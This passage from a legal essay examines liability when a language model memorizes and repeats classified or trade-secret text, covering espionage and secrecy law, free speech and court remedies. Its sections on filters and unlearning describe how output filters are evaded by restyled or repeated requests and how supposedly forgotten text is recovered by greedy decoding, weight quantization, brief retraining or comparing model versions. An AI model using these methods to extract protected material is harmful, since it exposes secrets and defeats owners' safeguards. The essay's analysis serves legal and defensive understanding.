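Suppose the FBI tells the developer that its model is reciting a classified Navy document. If the developer lets it continue, each new answer looks like a wilful communication. Notice has a similar effect in trade secret law, but section 793(e) also punishes someone who "willfully retains" defence information and fails to deliver it to the official entitled to receive it. Blocking those answers but keeping the weights would probably avoid a trade secret claim, but it might not avoid this offence.

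The section doesn't require an official to ask for the information back, although the parallel offence for people who hold documents lawfully does. The developer can easily hand over the copy in its training data, but how it could hand over a page spread across billions of weights and still sell the model is much less clear. A prosecutor would be unlikely to charge a company that reported the problem and followed the Navy's instructions, but a sensible developer would get those instructions in writing.

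Giving notice is also awkward for the government, because a useful warning has to identify the leaked text, which confirms to people without clearance that it is genuine. A large developer with defence contracts probably employs some cleared staff whom officials can brief. A small foreign company that publishes open-weight models usually does not, and may be outside the practical reach of American prosecutors.

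### Users, contractors and past prosecutions

A user who goes looking for secrets is at greater risk than the developer. Section 793(c) covers anyone who obtains a defence document "from any source whatever" in order to learn about national defence, with reason to believe that someone obtained or passed it on in violation of the Espionage Act. A model could be such a source. A foreign agent who uses thousands of prompts to recover Navy files would be covered if some of the files came from a criminal leak. Section 793(c) would not cover the rival's engineer, who only wanted to cure a coating.

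Companies that handle classified data for the government face stricter rules than companies that crawl the web. Under section 793(f), someone entrusted with defence information can be guilty if their gross negligence lets it leave its proper place, even if they did not act wilfully. A company that trained a model on secret files and then carelessly connected it to a network for uncleared staff might meet that test. An official who pastes a secret report into a public chatbot might also meet it.

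Another Atomic Energy Act provision, codified as *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, applies to current and former government contractors who knowingly communicate Restricted Data to an unauthorized person. It doesn't require a harmful purpose, and the penalty is only a fine of up to $12,500. Read literally, it could cover a developer that has a Pentagon contract and whose public model repeats nuclear data from an ordinary web crawl. But the developer would still have to communicate the data knowingly, and Congress was surely thinking of people who learned secrets through their government work.

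As of early December 2026, no prosecution over a model's output appears to be public. The usual defendants in secrecy cases are insiders and foreign agents. Mulligan and Elsea note that the United States has never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing a leak, but has charged people who were not the original leakers. One of them, WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. A developer that ignored an official warning would be a new kind of defendant, somewhere between a newspaper and WikiLeaks.

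### A leak does not declassify a document

Classified information can stay classified after a leak, whereas a trade secret loses its status once everyone in the trade can read it. Under Section 1.1(c) of Obama's order, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information. After the WikiLeaks release in 2010, the White House reminded federal employees that the cables were still classified even though newspapers had printed them. The order still seems to be in force, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* cited it in September 2026 as the governing text for most classified information. The main exception it gave was nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act.

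A developer's liability depends on the offence. Section 798 applies to information that is classified at the time of the violation, so an earlier leak is not a defence. Section 793 covers information relating to national defence, which courts have read to exclude information the government has made public or never tried to protect. In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), a federal appeals court held that official information stays protected until it is lawfully available, so a leak alone doesn't end the protection.

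Under *Squillacote*, the Navy's sheet would remain protected even if a dozen programmers had copied it, and so would a cable that millions of people had read in the *New York Times*. Protecting the cable seems hard to justify, because one more copy from a chatbot does almost no damage. A jury might well refuse to convict, and prosecutors have not charged the libraries and search engines that provide the same cables.

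### Does the First Amendment protect the developer?

*New York Times v. United States* (1971) is the Supreme Court's best-known decision on publishing secrets. The newspaper had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Court refused by six votes to three to stop it from printing them. The government must overcome a heavy presumption against any prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance.

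The decision does not protect a publisher from punishment after publication. Justice Byron White, who voted for the newspapers, wrote that a conviction might be possible even where an injunction was not. He thought the newspapers were on notice and would have to face the consequences if they printed anything covered by section 798. A developer that had received the FBI's warning would be in the same position.

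*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) seems more promising for a developer, because it did concern liability after publication. An unknown person had illegally recorded a phone call between two union officials, and a radio host played the tape on air. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the host even though he had reason to know the recording was illegal. He had taken no part in the interception, obtained the tape lawfully, and broadcast something of public concern.

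The developer also took no part in the leak, and it copied a page that anyone could open. But the comparison is weak in two ways. Just keeping the Navy's sheet may be an offence under section 793(e), which makes it harder to call the developer's possession lawful. Oven temperatures for a ship's coating are also unlikely to be a matter of public concern in the way that a union's threats during pay talks were. *Bartnicki* might protect the owner of a model that repeats a leaked report about an illegal surveillance programme, particularly if the press has already covered it. It offers less help if the model leaks commercial information, because the Court expressly left open whether its rule applied to trade secrets.

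### Is a model's answer anyone's speech?

These cases help only if the First Amendment covers a model's output. A model has no constitutional rights, so the speech would have to belong to the developer or the user. In May 2025, the judge hearing the mother's suit against Character.AI said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled before an appeals court considered the question.

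The law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects a language model's output, largely because of its readers' rights. The Supreme Court supported readers' rights in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The decision did not depend on the foreign publishers' rights.

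The argument from readers' rights is probably stronger than the argument that the answer is the developer's own expression, because nobody at the developer chose to say anything about coatings. If the developer called the answer its own speech, that would also help a prosecutor argue that the developer communicated the secret, and help a trade secret owner argue that the answer did not come from "another information content provider" under Section 230.

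A reader's right to receive information does not extend to classified information. Courts allow the government to punish some disclosures even when they are plainly speech. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a naval intelligence analyst who had given satellite photographs to a magazine. Even if a court treated a model's output as protected speech, the developer would have to persuade it that this particular disclosure deserved protection.

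### Secrets assembled from public facts

A model might produce something that would be classified if an official had written it, even without access to any classified document. For example, it could combine shipyard job advertisements, budget tables and port photographs to accurately predict when a fleet will be unable to sail.

Governments have long worried that people could piece together a secret from unclassified material. Section 1.7(e) of Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none of them reveals separately. DefenseScoop mentions the same "aggregate" effect as a risk of automated declassification, since an adversary can combine material released bit by bit. A language model makes this easier for anyone to attempt.

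Under the order, information, including a compilation, can be classified only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and an authorized official decides to classify it. A model's answer to a member of the public normally meets neither condition. If a government contractor's employee gets the same answer at work and believes it should be classified, the order requires the employee to protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

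The Espionage Act doesn't depend on classification, so in theory it could still apply. The best precedent against applying it is *United States v. Heine* (1945). Edmund Heine had collected information about American aircraft production from magazines, catalogues, conversations and other open sources, and sent reports to Germany. Judge Learned Hand's court overturned his espionage conviction because the armed forces had never tried to keep the information secret. If Heine could lawfully compile such reports for a foreign power, a developer whose model answers a question about a fleet from public sources is in a much better position.

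Nuclear weapons are the exception because the Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on certain subjects, whether or not the government produced the data or an official classified it. On the government's reading, known as the "born secret" doctrine, a private physicist's new idea about weapon design is secret from the moment it exists. On that reading, a model's answer could also be secret as soon as the model generates it.

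The government tested the doctrine in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had put it together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily banned the article. He accepted that much of the information was public, but he thought bringing it together might help another country build the bomb sooner. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

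*Progressive* is therefore a weak precedent, but it is the closest one to a model that assembles a weapons secret from public sources. It suggests that a court may treat the assembly itself as dangerous. The defendant in that case knew exactly what it was about to publish, because the government had read the draft. A developer usually learns of a model's answer after the user does, if at all, so its lack of knowledge is a better defence than the First Amendment.

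Developers also have difficulty knowing what remains secret, because the list of secrets is itself partly secret. They can reduce the risk by working with the government. In August 2025, Anthropic said that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, had built a filter that distinguished harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. Such cooperation teaches a developer more about the danger, which could count against it if it ignored the filter's alarms. But a company that uses the filter properly has good evidence that it did not expect its model to help anyone build a weapon.

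A model's unreliability also makes prosecution harder. A wrong answer about a weapon may not reveal anything secret, so the government may have to confirm that the answer is accurate to prove its case. American courts have procedures for handling classified evidence, but a prosecution still draws attention to an answer that hardly anyone may have seen.

### Official secrets in the United Kingdom

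Mulligan and Elsea report that commentators often contrast the patchwork of American laws with the UK's Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers many classes of government information more broadly. The Act is strictest with current and former members of the intelligence services, who can commit an offence by disclosing anything they learned in that work.

Section 5 applies to outsiders, such as journalists and potentially developers, who receive and pass on protected information that a government employee or contractor disclosed without authority. They must know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that the Act protects the information. For defence and intelligence material, their disclosure must also be damaging, and they must know or have reasonable cause to believe that it would be. The maximum sentence is two years.

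If the sheet had belonged to the Royal Navy, the developer would probably not be guilty before a warning, for much the same reason as in the United States. It could be guilty after a warning, because "reasonable cause to believe" is easier to prove than wilfulness. But the disclosure must also cause damage, so the developer would have a good defence if newspapers had already published the sheet. The House of Lords held in *R v Shayler* (2002) that the Act has no general public interest defence for members of the intelligence services.

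British law is clearer about retention than section 793(e). Under section 8 of the 1989 Act, a recipient who keeps a protected document commits an offence by failing to obey an official direction to return or dispose of it. The developer would know when its duty began and what it had to do, although it would be open to question whether the model's weights count as a document.

The National Security Act 2023 replaced Britain's older espionage laws and carries much heavier penalties. Section 1 makes it an offence, punishable by life imprisonment, to obtain, copy, keep, disclose or "provide access to" protected information. The last phrase fits a company that offers a model to the public. Protected information includes anything you would reasonably expect the government to restrict access to, so it might include a secret that a model assembled from public facts.

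The offence has two further requirements that would exclude an ordinary developer. The defendant must act for a purpose that they know, or ought reasonably to know, is prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests, and they must act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant meets neither requirement merely because foreign officials can subscribe to it.

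Section 2 of the same Act makes it a separate offence, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to obtain or disclose trade secrets without authority where there is a similar link to a foreign power. It could apply to the original process sheet, which was never classified. If the rival manufacturer belonged to a foreign state and the engineer asked for the rest of the sheet on that state's behalf, the second prompt might be a serious crime in Britain as well as a civil wrong.

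## What can a court order once a secret is in a model?

A court can order a developer to stop its model from disclosing a secret, remove the secret from the model, withdraw the model, or pay the secret's owner. The orders that are cheap to carry out leave the secret in the weights, and those that reliably remove it can cost far more than the secret is worth.

The DTSA lets an American judge forbid the use or disclosure of a secret and require "affirmative actions" to protect it. Article 12 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive lets a judge order the destruction of electronic files that contain the secret. Neither law mentions models, so the judge would have to choose among the measures below, listed from least to most drastic.

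| Order | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block the output | Stops most users of a hosted service from seeing the text; the secret stays in the weights | Little for one document, plus some harmless answers blocked by mistake |
| Remove the text from the training data | Protects future models only | A search for copies and near-copies |
| Alter the weights | Makes the model less likely to produce the text, often reversibly | Some computing and testing, and perhaps worse answers on related subjects |
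| Retrain without the text | Produces a model that never saw it | Months of work and possibly hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Withdraw or destroy the model | Ends disclosure from the developer's own copies | All the income from the model |

### Filters and training data

The simplest filter compares each answer with the protected text and blocks a match. Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that users could get round the one in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, by asking for the same text in a slightly different style. Newer filters are models that judge what an answer means. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested one on requests for help with weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Machine-written attempts to get round the safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without the filter and 4.4% with it. Running the filter increased computing use by about 24%, though later versions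 add less.

Blocking one process sheet is easier than blocking everything about weapons, so a filter for the sheet may well work better. But if each attempt to get past it had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 16 attempts would be enough for an even chance of getting the sheet.

The developer also has to know the secret to block it. The coatings maker could instead supply a fingerprint of each passage, which is a short code computed from the text. It is hard to recover a long passage from its fingerprint, but anyone could recover an oven temperature by computing the fingerprint of every possible temperature until one matched. The coatings maker would therefore want a confidentiality order before handing over anything that covers the figures by themselves.

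Deleting the sheet from the training data doesn't change the existing model, but it's a good way to protect the next one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats before training, which added less than 1% to the computation required. The resulting models still lacked the knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens about the subject. Removing one document, rather than a whole topic as in that study, also requires finding altered copies and fragments, because models can learn to complete the text from those alone. Before deleting anything, the developer should leave a sealed copy with its lawyers or the court, since the training data is evidence.

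### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning is further training meant to stop a finished model from producing particular text while preserving its other abilities. One method reverses ordinary training by making the correct next token in that text less likely.

Unlearning can seem more effective than it is. A model that gives each correct token in half the process sheet a probability of 0.998 has, as calculated earlier, an even chance of writing that half correctly. If unlearning lowers each probability to 0.98, the chance falls to about 0.13%, and someone who tests the model with a few dozen prompts will probably conclude that the sheet is gone. But the correct token is still the most likely one at every step, so anyone who can make the model always choose its most likely token will get the entire passage.

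Experiments have found much the same weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models kept on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, which people often do to run a model on a cheaper computer. In late 2024, Deeb and Roger trained "unlearned" models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on the others.

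One more thorough method, tested in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), applies unlearning to a model and then trains a partly scrambled copy to imitate the result. The copy resisted recovery of the removed material about as well as a model retrained on clean data, using 60–80% of the computing power. The experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, so they don't show that the method would work at that scale. In Bloomberg Government, Pierce and Phemester call unlearning experimental and say the closest thing to a remedy is rebuilding the system on clean data.

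A judge who orders unlearning should therefore specify how to test it. An independent expert who has the sheet could check the model's most likely continuations, round the weights, retrain the model briefly on similar documents, and check again. Unlearning combined with a filter may be good enough for a model that only the developer runs, because outsiders can't round or retrain the weights, but the combination is much less convincing for a model that anyone can download.

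### Retraining, and why released weights can't be recalled

Retraining is the most reliable remedy because the new model is never trained on the secret. Bloomberg Government cites estimates of roughly $78 million to train GPT-4 and $191 million to train Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, and the largest current ones probably cost more. OpenAI told the Munich court that training a new model takes six months.

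Even retraining a model without the secret can fail to protect it if someone still has the old model. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), Wu, Pang and colleagues compared a model from before a deletion with one retrained without the deleted data. They used the differences as clues to what was missing, and in some tests this doubled the amount of deleted text they could extract. A developer that publishes a corrected version of an open-weight model may therefore help people who have the old version find what was removed.

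A developer can switch off a hosted model in minutes but has no such control over weights that people have downloaded, because they can run without an internet connection or any further contact with the developer. Users also make altered versions under other names. Meta gave researchers its first Llama model in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests didn't remove them from circulation.

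An American injunction binds the parties, their agents and people who knowingly act together with them, but not thousands of strangers who downloaded the model before the case began. The coatings maker could ask hosting sites to remove the model and write to companies that use it, which would give each of them notice. That might slow the spread, but it would also tell more people that the model contains the sheet.

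### The orders against OpenAI and Suno

No court appears to have ordered any of this for a trade secret in a language model, so the Munich copyright cases are the nearest guide. In the OpenAI case, LG München I prohibited the company from reproducing the lyrics in its models or outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must tell GEMA how extensively it used the lyrics and how much revenue it earned from them. It also owes damages, which can't be calculated until GEMA has that information. So far, the only compensation with a set amount is €4,620.70 for GEMA's legal costs before the suit.

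The court let OpenAI decide how to comply, but a filter would satisfy only the ban on outputs. Hogan Lovells says the ban on copies in the model covers infrastructure in Germany, so OpenAI might be able to comply with it by moving the models to another country.

OpenAI asked for a six-month grace period, arguing that an immediate ban would be disproportionate because its technology is so useful in education and research. The court refused. OpenAI had known of the complaint since GEMA's letter of November 6, 2024, more than a year earlier, and could have trained a new model in that time. It could also buy a licence, and the public could use other companies' models. If a developer receives a letter about a secret, a German court may count the time it had to act from that day.

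The Suno judgment contains similar orders. For the ban on training in the United States, LG München I applied the American test from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), under which a court considers whether the harm is irreparable, whether money would be adequate, which side would suffer more and what the public interest requires. The judges held that damages could compensate GEMA only for past harm, since nobody could predict how often the model would reproduce the songs in future. They also counted it against Suno that it had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloads.

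Conventus Law points out that the judgment leaves open whether later versions of Suno's model fall under the ban and whether American courts would enforce it. The owner of a secret should ask for an order that covers any model containing the text, rather than one that lists version numbers.

A copyright injunction often ends in a licence. About two weeks after the ruling, Suno announced a deal with the music company BMG, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). GEMA exists to sell licences, and its songs are worth more when more people hear them. But the coatings maker's process loses value each time someone learns it, so its owner may refuse to license it at any price the developer would pay.

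### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than the Munich court. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel recount that in 2019 the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected without proper consent. The FTC later settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, and required it to delete both the models and the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

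The settlement covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data and gave the company 90 days to comply, according to Mintz (2024). In January 2022 the company confirmed that it had complied. Similar settlements followed with the education company Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and WW, formerly Weight Watchers. WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to Mondaq's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms*.

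Clarifai, a face-recognition company, was in a position more like the developer's. In 2014 it received about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid, which broke its own privacy policy by sharing them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai told the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. OkCupid and its affiliate paid no financial penalty. The proposed order would forbid them from misrepresenting how they handle data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026).

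Taken literally, "in whole or in part" would cover a language model trained on one stolen page. But Everalbum and the companies after it agreed to their orders, so no judge had to decide whether destruction was proportionate. A face-recognition model also depends far more on its training photos than a language model depends on a single document. The EU directive allows a judge to order the recall or destruction of "infringing goods", which it defines as goods that significantly benefit from an unlawfully used secret. A general-purpose model hardly benefits from two pages about coatings. The argument for destruction would be much stronger against a small model that a rival had fine-tuned on the coatings maker's files.

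The FTC acts for consumers, and the coatings maker can't sue under the FTC's statute. But the coatings maker can cite these settlements as evidence that companies can delete models when they have to.

### A developer that trained before it had notice

Trade secret law makes some allowance for a party that innocently built something around another's secret. Section 2(b) of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act allows a court, in exceptional circumstances, to let the defendant continue using the secret in exchange for a reasonable royalty. The Act gives the example of a defendant that changed its position before it had notice. The royalty lasts only as long as the court could have banned the use. The DTSA has a similar rule but doesn't include the example.

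Article 13(3) of the EU directive lets a court order compensation in place of an injunction or destruction if the defendant asks for it and meets all of these conditions:

- When it used or disclosed the secret, it neither knew nor ought to have known that the secret came from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully.
- The order would cause it disproportionate harm.
- Money appears to be a reasonably satisfactory remedy for the owner.

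If a court orders payment instead of a ban on use, the payment can't exceed what a licence would have cost for the time the ban would have lasted. The United Kingdom has a similar rule.

The developer in the invented example trained its model months before the June letter. If the coatings maker demanded retraining, the developer would have a good case against it under either law, because retraining might cost $100 million and a filter would prevent most of the harm. The developer would have almost no case against a demand for only the filter, since adding one would not harm it disproportionately.

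These rules suit a factory that has unknowingly built its production line around a stolen method, because the factory can pay a royalty and still keep the method secret. If a developer paid a royalty and let its model keep answering questions with the process sheet, the answers would destroy the secret. A court would therefore probably order the developer to stop the model from disclosing the sheet, and would consider payment only as a substitute for removing the sheet from the weights.

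Timing also makes the European rule difficult to apply. The coatings maker would argue that each answer after June is a new disclosure by a developer that now knows the truth. The developer would reply that the relevant use was training, and would cite a recital in the directive about people who acquire a secret in good faith and learn of the problem later. The developer probably has the better argument about keeping its weights, because the recital would make little sense if a warning letter always removed the protection.

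German courts might be less willing to treat the developer as innocent. German copyright law has a comparable rule for infringers who acted neither deliberately nor negligently, but LG München I refused to apply it to OpenAI. The court found that OpenAI had known since 2021 that its models memorize training data, because researchers had confirmed their results with the company that year. Germany's trade secret statute also excludes negligent infringers. A judge could therefore find a developer negligent if it knows about memorization and trains on a web crawl without looking for confidential documents. But the Munich court relied on a copyright user's strict duty to check that it has permission for each work, and a developer can't ask permission to use a secret it doesn't know exists.

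### Can money make up for a lost secret?

American courts have often presumed that disclosing a secret causes irreparable harm. In *Faiveley v. Wabtec* (2009), a federal appeals court limited that presumption in a dispute over train brakes. The court reasoned that money damages may well be enough if the defendant will only use the secret in its own business, but that there is a danger of irreparable harm if the defendant is likely to pass the secret on. A public chatbot plainly poses that danger.

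Bloomberg Government reports that the court in *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over self-driving cars, treated the harm as irreparable once a secret had been absorbed into an engineering process, because nobody could reliably separate it out.

An injunction is most valuable while few people know the secret. Once the whole trade knows it, the owner can do little except claim money. Under the DTSA, the owner can recover its loss, plus any gain the defendant made that the loss doesn't already include (unjust enrichment). Alternatively, the court can award a reasonable royalty, the price a willing buyer and seller would have agreed for a licence. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award an additional sum of up to twice the damages. EU law has similar measures, but courts there generally award damages only against a party that knew or should have known it was acting unlawfully.

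The figures for the process sheet are invented. The coatings maker earns a profit of $2 million a year from the coating. The rival's trial batch works, and its copy takes 30% of that profit for three years. The rival makes a profit of $1.2 million on $8 million in sales of the coating, and $300,000 of its profit comes from customers the coatings maker would never have had. In July, a month after the letter, the assistant gives the sheet to a second manufacturer, which takes another 20% of the coatings maker's profit for three years.

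| Measure | Claim against the rival | Claim against the developer for the July answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profits | 30% × $2 million × 3 = $1.8 million | 20% × $2 million × 3 = $1.2 million |
| Additional unjust enrichment | $300,000 | Almost nothing |
| Total | $2.1 million | $1.2 million |
| Reasonable royalty instead | 5% × $8 million = $400,000 | No realistic price |

The developer probably owes nothing in the United States for the April answer to the rival, because it had no notice then. It also gained very little from the sheet. Suppose it earned $3 billion from a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The sheet and its dozen copies came to about 8,600 tokens, so their proportional share of the revenue is less than $2. A court might divide the revenue another way, but it's hard to think of a method that gives a large figure.

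A royalty is also awkward, because the two sides would never have agreed on a price. If the process would have stayed secret for five more years, the coatings maker would want close to $10 million for permission to tell everyone. The developer would pay nothing, because it doesn't need the sheet. In *University Computing v. Lykes-Youngstown* (1974), a federal appeals court said that a secret's value to its owner is an appropriate measure when the defendant has destroyed the secret by publishing it. That measure makes the most sense if the assistant has spread the process through the whole trade, but lost profits are closer to the harm if only two manufacturers have it.

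Proof would be harder than the arithmetic, because the coatings maker would have to show that the second manufacturer got the process from the July answer, not from the rival or the copies still online. The developer's chat logs could settle this, so the coatings maker should use its first letter to the court to request an order preserving them.

### EU product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for harm from defective products, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

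The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, which limits its use to an owner who can't prove what a developer knew. It compensates people, not companies, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The coatings maker couldn't claim under it because the maker is a company, its sheet is professional data, and the leak neither destroyed nor corrupted the sheet. Under the directive's recitals, purely economic loss and breaches of privacy don't by themselves create liability.

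The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It might have helped the coatings maker connect a developer's carelessness to the leak, but they would still have had to prove that the developer was at fault.
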